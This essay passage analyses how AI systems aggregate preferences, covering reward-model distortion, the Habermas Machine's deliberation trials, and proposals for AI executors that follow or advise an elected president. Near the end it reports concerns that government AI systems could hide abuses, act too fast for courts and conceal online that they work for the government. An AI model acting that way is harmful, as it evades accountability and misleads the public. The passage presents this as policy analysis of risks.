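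If each user supplies one comparison and there are many outputs, no method can do better than guess which output is a, however many users take part. Gölz and colleagues prove that every method then has a distortion of at least

(β/2) × (1 + e⁻ᵝ) / (1 − e⁻ᵝ),

or about 2.5 when β is 5. The standard method does worse. Its distortion can grow exponentially with β when developers keep the model close to its original behaviour, and for some ways of choosing the pairs it has no upper limit. These results treat one prompt at a time and ignore errors in generalising to new ones, so they are not estimates of how much benefit real chatbots lose.

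One method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the best possible guarantee however developers sample the pairs. It looks for what social choice theorists call a maximal lottery, a mixture of outputs that no other mixture beats on average in head-to-head comparisons. With the seven voters, it always chooses option a. For the invented school-aid cycle, the probabilities are 36 per cent for no aid, 30 per cent for aid to public schools only, and 34 per cent for aid to both kinds of school.

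A mixture may suit a chatbot well, because it can give different answers to different people, but an education agency has to apply one law. The agency could draw lots with these probabilities, which would be fair in a sense, but a majority would still prefer another law to whichever one it drew.

Asking raters for more information helps too. Halpern and colleagues report that under some assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how different kinds of preference are distributed in the population. Developers could then pursue many different goals, but they would have to pick one. No number of comparisons can show, for example, whether to add people's benefits or multiply them. If one output gives everybody a benefit of 2, and another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1, adding produces a tie, while multiplying favours the first output.

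Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, make this choice explicit. They assume that each person's benefit is a weighted sum of known features of an outcome. A planner can then maximise total benefit while limiting the harm to any person or group. They also identify methods under which no one gains by misreporting their preferences, including holding a separate vote on each decision the system will face and following the preferences of one person chosen at random. Either method may give up some total benefit, and the planner has to decide whether that is worthwhile.

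### The Habermas Machine

Reward models aggregate preferences as a by-product of training. In 2024 Google DeepMind published the Habermas Machine, a system designed to aggregate opinions and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It drafts statements that a group of people with different views might endorse.

Participants in groups of up to five wrote short opinions on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements. A second predicted how each participant would rank them, and the system used those predictions to simulate an election. Participants then ranked the leading drafts themselves, saw the winner and wrote criticisms of it. The system produced revised drafts, which the group also ranked. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

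Both the simulated and the real elections used the Schulze method, which compares options by majority vote. In a three-way cycle it gives the same result as Condorcet's remedy, so it would choose no aid in the school-aid example. The designers chose it partly because near-identical drafts do not distort its result.

According to *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), 5,734 people took part, and they rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased than those of human mediators. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56 per cent preferred the machine's statements, a modest advantage. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) adds that groups were less divided afterwards and that a representative British sample gave similar results. After the round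 of criticism, the statements gave minority opinions more weight than was proportionate to their numbers.

This is good evidence that the machine can write statements people like, but weaker evidence that the statements express a collective will. Five people who disagree about the voting age might all endorse a sentence about listening to the young, and an official would learn nothing from it about whether to register 16-year-olds. The drafting model also sets the agenda, because its drafts are the only candidates in the simulated election. Tessler and colleagues report that they excluded exact duplicates but did nothing else to make the drafts diverse.

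### Larger groups and fewer meetings

Tessler and colleagues suggest scaling up in stages. A thousand residents could form 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among groups of ten tables, and finally among the ten groups. Residents could inspect the statement at each stage, which would make errors easier to find.

But the result could depend on who sits at which table. If a simple majority decided each stage, 216 people out of 1,000 could prevail, provided they sat six to a table at six tables in each of six groups. The Habermas Machine searches for broad agreement instead of a bare majority, so the risk of a minority prevailing may be smaller, but experiments with groups of five cannot show how much smaller.

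Another system, which Sara Fish and colleagues described in 2023, produces a short list of statements instead of just one. It aims to ensure that a statement on the list represents each sufficiently large group with a shared view. For a list of five statements and 100 people, a group of 20 is large enough. Such a list can represent disagreement accurately, but someone else still has to make the decision.

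*Habermolt* (2026) identifies a different limit, the time people still have to spend reading, writing and coming back as the discussion develops. It proposes delegating the deliberation to AI representatives, which would save time but give participants fewer chances to rank drafts and object to them. Those rankings and objections are the main checks on the machine's predictions.

### Whether the output should bind anyone

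The best argument for giving such a system binding power starts from the weakness of elections. If every voting method gives an imperfect picture of what people want, it seems odd to insist on one of the crudest. A ballot paper records only a mark beside a name, while a machine could take in each person's reasons, in any language, and include people who would never attend a meeting. It could also spare people from having to choose between party platforms. After the Brexit referendum, it could have asked Leave voters what kind of exit they wanted.

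Revel and Pénigaud reject this argument. They accept that no popular will exists independently of the methods people use to represent it, but conclude from this that a machine's summary should work like a compass, helping a public find its way without fixing the route. They say such tools should be "bending rather than binding". Tessler and colleagues likewise say that the Habermas Machine's outputs are proposals for people to revise, approve or reject.

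One of Revel and Pénigaud's reasons is that voters can see that an election treats them equally, since each has one vote and anyone can understand the count. Few people could check how a language model weighed their paragraph against a neighbour's. This objection applies fully to the Habermas Machine's drafting and predictions, but less to its counting of rankings, which follows a public rule. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants their predicted rankings and letting them correct mistakes, but relying more on such corrections would make the system more like an ordinary vote.

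They also worry that if people believed a machine understood their wishes better than they did themselves, they would find it hard to justify disagreeing with it. A government could then dismiss its opponents as people who did not know their own minds. Riker feared the same of leaders who claim to speak for the people.

Consent can answer some of these objections in a small group. A neighbourhood association might agree in advance to adopt whatever statement the machine produces, as long as members can repeal it at the next meeting. Their agreement would then bind them, much like a convention for settling disputes, even if nobody believed that the machine had discovered their collective will. A state that did the same would also bind millions of people who had never taken part.

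Accountability is harder to provide. The officials who carried out Brexit could name the ministers and MPs who had chosen its form. An official enforcing a computed policy could name the engineers who chose the drafting model, the training data and the voting rule, but voters cannot remove engineers at an election. If an AI system instead followed an elected president's orders, voters could at least remove the president.

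## An AI executor that follows an elected leader, 2025 to 2026

An AI system that takes orders from an elected president only has to find out what one person wants, rather than compute a collective preference. The usual democratic argument for such obedience is that the whole nation elects the president, so obeying the president amounts to obeying the people.

### The chain from officials to voters

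The US Supreme Court has used the first half of this argument in cases about the president's power to dismiss officials. In *Free Enterprise Fund* (2010), it wrote that the Constitution requires "a President chosen by the entire Nation" to oversee the execution of the laws. In *Seila Law* (2020), it added that the entire nation elects only the president and vice president. Both cases support the unitary executive theory, under which all executive power belongs to the president, who must therefore be able to control everyone who uses it.

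In June 2026, the Supreme Court went further in *Trump v. Slaughter*, striking down by six votes to three a limit on the president's power to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. A 1914 statute had allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Donald Trump had dismissed two Democratic members because keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Chief Justice John Roberts quoted James Madison's description of a "chain of dependence", in which officers at every level depend on the president, and the president on the community.

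Madison's chain resembles the transmission belt, but it requires only that each person answer to the next, not that voters have sent any instructions. Roberts relied mainly on the Constitution's text and history, which social choice theory doesn't address. His democratic argument was that when officials use power badly, people know "whom to blame" and "whom to fire". This argument is close to Riker's liberal interpretation of voting, and it can justify obeying the president without showing that the president's orders express a popular will.

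The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes the limits of the ruling. On the same day, the Court upheld job protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank. It also left open whether presidents may directly dismiss lower-ranking officers. Three justices dissented, including Kagan, whose 2001 article on presidential control Roberts cited in support of his opinion.

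Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the majority but asked whether Congress would have given independent agencies so much power if it had known that presidents would control them. This matters for faithful execution because an official who obeys the president may use a power in ways the lawmakers who granted it would not have allowed.

### Dahl on presidential mandates

Presidents often claim that by electing them, voters endorsed their policies. In his inaugural address in January 2025, Trump called his election "a mandate to completely and totally reverse a horrible betrayal". The American political scientist Robert Dahl had attacked such claims in a 1988 lecture and published an article on the subject in 1990.

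Dahl (1988), in *The Pseudodemocratization of the American Presidency*, traces the idea to Andrew Jackson, president from 1829 to 1837, and credits Woodrow Wilson with its standard form. In 1887 Wilson wrote that the mind of a popular sovereign has no definite location, but by 1908 he was calling the president's voice "the only national voice in affairs".

Dahl divides the theory into four steps:

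1. An election gives the winner legal authority.
2. It reveals whom the largest group of voters wanted as president.
3. It also reveals that a clear majority prefer the winner because of his policies and want him to pursue them.
4. The president's policies should therefore prevail when Congress disagrees.

Dahl accepts the first two steps. The third may be false, because a ballot records a name but not the reason for choosing it, and the fourth depends on the third. He draws on Stanley Kelley's study of election surveys, which covered the landslides of 1964 and 1972. Some of the winners' main policies had the support of large majorities of the people who cared about them, but at most 21 per cent of respondents gave any one of those policies as a reason for liking the winner or his party. In 1980 many of Ronald Reagan's voters were mainly voting against Jimmy Carter.

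Dahl also points out that Democratic candidates for the House won 52 per cent of the vote in 1984, when Reagan won re-election in a landslide. This is weaker evidence, because a voter can support a president's programme and still like a local representative from the other party.

Kelley thought surveys could establish a mandate even though election results could not. Dahl agrees this is possible in principle, but says the analysis is complex and usually arrives long after presidents have claimed a mandate. Faster polling helps with the delay, but it creates another problem for the theory. A poll showing that most people want a policy is equally good evidence whoever won the election, so it could just as easily support the loser's programme.

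Trump's claim fails even the simplest of Dahl's tests, because he won slightly less than half of the popular vote in 2024. In Dahl's view, an election gives the president and members of Congress alike the authority and opportunity to seek support for their policies by constitutional means. An executor that accepted this would obey the president's lawful orders but would not treat his victory as a reason to override a statute.

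### Winning an election and losing every issue

Dahl's third step could fail because of the Ostrogorski paradox, even if everyone voted on policy and pollsters knew every opinion. In the earlier example of this paradox, a party won while opposing three popular proposals. Douglas Rae and Hans Daudt named the paradox in 1976 after Moisei Ostrogorski. According to *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014), his 1902 treatise criticised party-based representation and favoured procedures inspired by direct democracy.

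The same pattern can arise among five voters in a presidential election. Suppose candidates X and Y disagree about tariffs, asylum and oil drilling. Two voters agree with Y on everything, and each of the other three agrees with Y on a different issue and with X on the remaining two. X wins by three votes to two, and X's supporters prefer X because of X's policies, but on each issue three of the five voters agree with Y.

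X could reply that a majority still prefers X's whole programme to Y's, and that the ballot offered only those two. With only two programmes, there is no majority cycle. But the country could adopt other combinations of policies, and *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023) explains that the paradox is equivalent to Condorcet's once every combination is an option.

X's programme can be written as XXX, with one letter for each issue. If voters always prefer the programme that matches their views on more issues, a majority would change XXX to XXY, then to XYY, and then to YYY. But a majority would also prefer XXX to YYY, which completes the cycle.

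When there are more issues, a candidate can win with much less support for each policy. Suppose 101 voters each choose between two candidates, X and Y, by which one they agree with on more of 101 issues. X wins if 51 voters each agree with X on 51 issues, even if the other 50 voters agree with X on none. That makes 51 × 51, or 2,601, agreements. If they are spread evenly across the issues, none of X's positions has more than 26 supporters out of 101.

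This is an extreme case, and some patterns of opinion rule the paradox out. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombes Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (2025) proves that it cannot occur if all voters give the issues the same weights and their views are "single-switch". Roughly, this means the issues can be put in an order, with the labels X and Y swapped on some if necessary, so that no voter changes sides more than once from first to last. The five voters' views are not single-switch in any order, even with labels swapped.

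### A model of the president

Until now, a president's positions have reached most government offices slowly, if at all. In an October 2025 lecture, the American law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued that AI could change this. No president can supervise nearly three million employees or form a view on more than 20 or 30 major issues. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), he imagines developers training a model, which he calls "TrumpGPT", on a president's speeches, social media posts and executive orders.

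Agencies would run every memo and recommendation through the model to check whether it matched the president's priorities. The model would also generate presidential "opinions" on questions the president had never considered, such as wetlands permits, organic food labels or rural broadband. To keep the model accurate, staff would show the president a sample of its decisions and ask for corrections.

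Parts of this are already possible. Rozenshtein reports that the Department of Government Efficiency, a Trump administration office set up to cut the bureaucracy, used a Meta language model to classify federal employees' replies to an email about their jobs. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*, the government's inventory in April 2026 listed 3,611 uses of AI, and agencies classed 445 of them as high-impact. The inventory covers every kind of AI, so it shows how many places such a model could reach but is not evidence that agencies are using one.

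Rozenshtein offers the scenario as a warning. He argues that if the president alone speaks for the nation, putting a copy of the president's preferences in every office looks like the most democratic arrangement. He considers this an absurd but logical conclusion of the Court's reasoning. The conclusion follows from the idea of a mandate, but not from Roberts's argument about blame, which requires only that someone who can be removed be responsible for each decision.

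### Whose answer it is

If a president has announced a position on drilling and the model repeats it, the president has made the choice. But if he has never considered wetlands permits, he has made no decision for the model to discover, so its answer has to come from somewhere else.

Suppose a president made 12 statements two years ago that suggest looser wetland rules, and four this month that suggest stricter ones. Developers have to decide how quickly an AI executor should discount old statements.

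| Weight of old statements | Looser rules | Stricter rules | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never falls | 12 | 4 | Looser |
| Halves every two years | 6 | 4 | Looser |
| Halves every year | 3 | 4 | Stricter |

The president's words are the same in each row, and only the builders' formula differs. A real language model's answer would also depend on its original training and on which statements it treated as relevant, so the builders would influence the choice without consciously making it, and they might not know why the model chose one answer over the other.

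In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a conversation with Rozenshtein, the law professor Jack Goldsmith doubted that a model could reliably predict a president's wishes. His example was a US attack on a boat in September 2025, in which a military commander ordered a second strike that Trump later said he would not have wanted. Rozenshtein thought Trump would have ordered the strike himself if he had expected no bad publicity, but conceded that Trump's preferences are unstable and that he may have had no preference in this case. Rozenshtein replied that a model need not be perfect, only closer to the president's wishes than the officials who decide now. That is a fair test only when the president has wishes to compare their decisions with.

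Asking the president to review a sample of the model's answers helps only a little. If agencies put a million questions to the model each year and the president reviews 20 answers a week, he sees about one in a thousand. He might also have approved the opposite answer just as readily, so his approval makes him responsible for the policy but doesn't show that he already wanted it.

A president who orders agencies to follow a model is responsible for the results, much as he is for his appointees' decisions. That responsibility may be enough for Roberts's argument, but it doesn't make each of the model's answers the president's own, and it gives even less reason to attribute them to the people who elected him.

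### A model that advises the president

Jason DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, thinks information flowing up to the president will bring a bigger change than preferences flowing down. *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* (DiNapoli, 2026), his response to Rozenshtein published by Lawfare, describes a single system in the Oval Office. It would draw on specialised AI agents, perhaps one for each major department, and recommend courses of action. He imagines President Kennedy consulting it during the Cuban missile crisis.

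DiNapoli expects presidents to adopt such a system because their subordinates and company executives already use AI. In a survey he cites, 44 per cent of senior executives said AI insights would lead them to override a decision they had planned to make. He asks whether the Constitution would allow a president to defer to AI in this way or requires independent judgment. Government lawyers have concluded that presidents cannot delegate some decisions, such as whether to approve a bill.

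An AI adviser of this kind would have some of the power of an agenda setter. A president with a consistent ranking would choose the same policy regardless of the order of the options, but he could not choose an option that the adviser left out. If he adopted its recommendations and developers then trained Rozenshtein's model on his statements, the outputs of both systems could match his views almost perfectly, partly because the adviser had shaped those views.

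### What officials who resist can claim

Goldsmith also asks why anyone should call the arrangement a dictatorship if the AI obeys the law and voters elect the president. "The president's elected; the bureaucracy isn't," he says. It is a good question, because officials who resist a president do not represent the popular will either. In the example with five voters, an official who blocked X's tariffs could say that most voters opposed them. But if officials blocked X's policies on all three issues and kept Y's in place, they would carry out the programme that lost the election.

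Rozenshtein also mentions the view that a balance among the president, Congress and the bureaucracy reflects the democratic will better than the president alone. This view faces the same difficulty as the claim of a mandate, because when the three disagree, someone still has to explain which combination of their positions is the people's will, and why.

The better arguments for keeping some resistance don't depend on a popular will. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, point out that human officials may refuse illegal orders because they have consciences and could face prosecution under a later president. Unless the law requires otherwise, they expect the government's AI systems to be built to obey. Such systems would keep secrets, whereas employees have exposed abuses such as the torture of prisoners at Abu Ghraib. The systems could also act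 too quickly for courts to intervene, and online they could hide that they worked for the government.

These risks also weaken the case for clear responsibility, because a single leader is easy to blame only if voters learn what the government has done. O'Keefe and colleagues don't oppose government use of AI, and they accept that helping presidents carry out their policies has benefits. Their research agenda includes whether AI systems could report abuses to Congress or comply automatically with court orders, and when delays caused by human officials protect liberty.

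Elections also give voters little control over a president's individual decisions. The five voters could re-elect X even though a majority would reverse each of X's three policies. The more decisions a president controls through AI, the more of them voters must judge with a single vote. The US Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice, so voters cannot punish a second-term president at the next election, though they can punish the president's party.

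Even so, voters may find it easier to control one leader they can remove than thousands of officials whose names they don't know. That gives an AI system the same reason to follow the leader's lawful orders as the town clerk had to obey the mayor, with the same exception for an order to cancel the next election.
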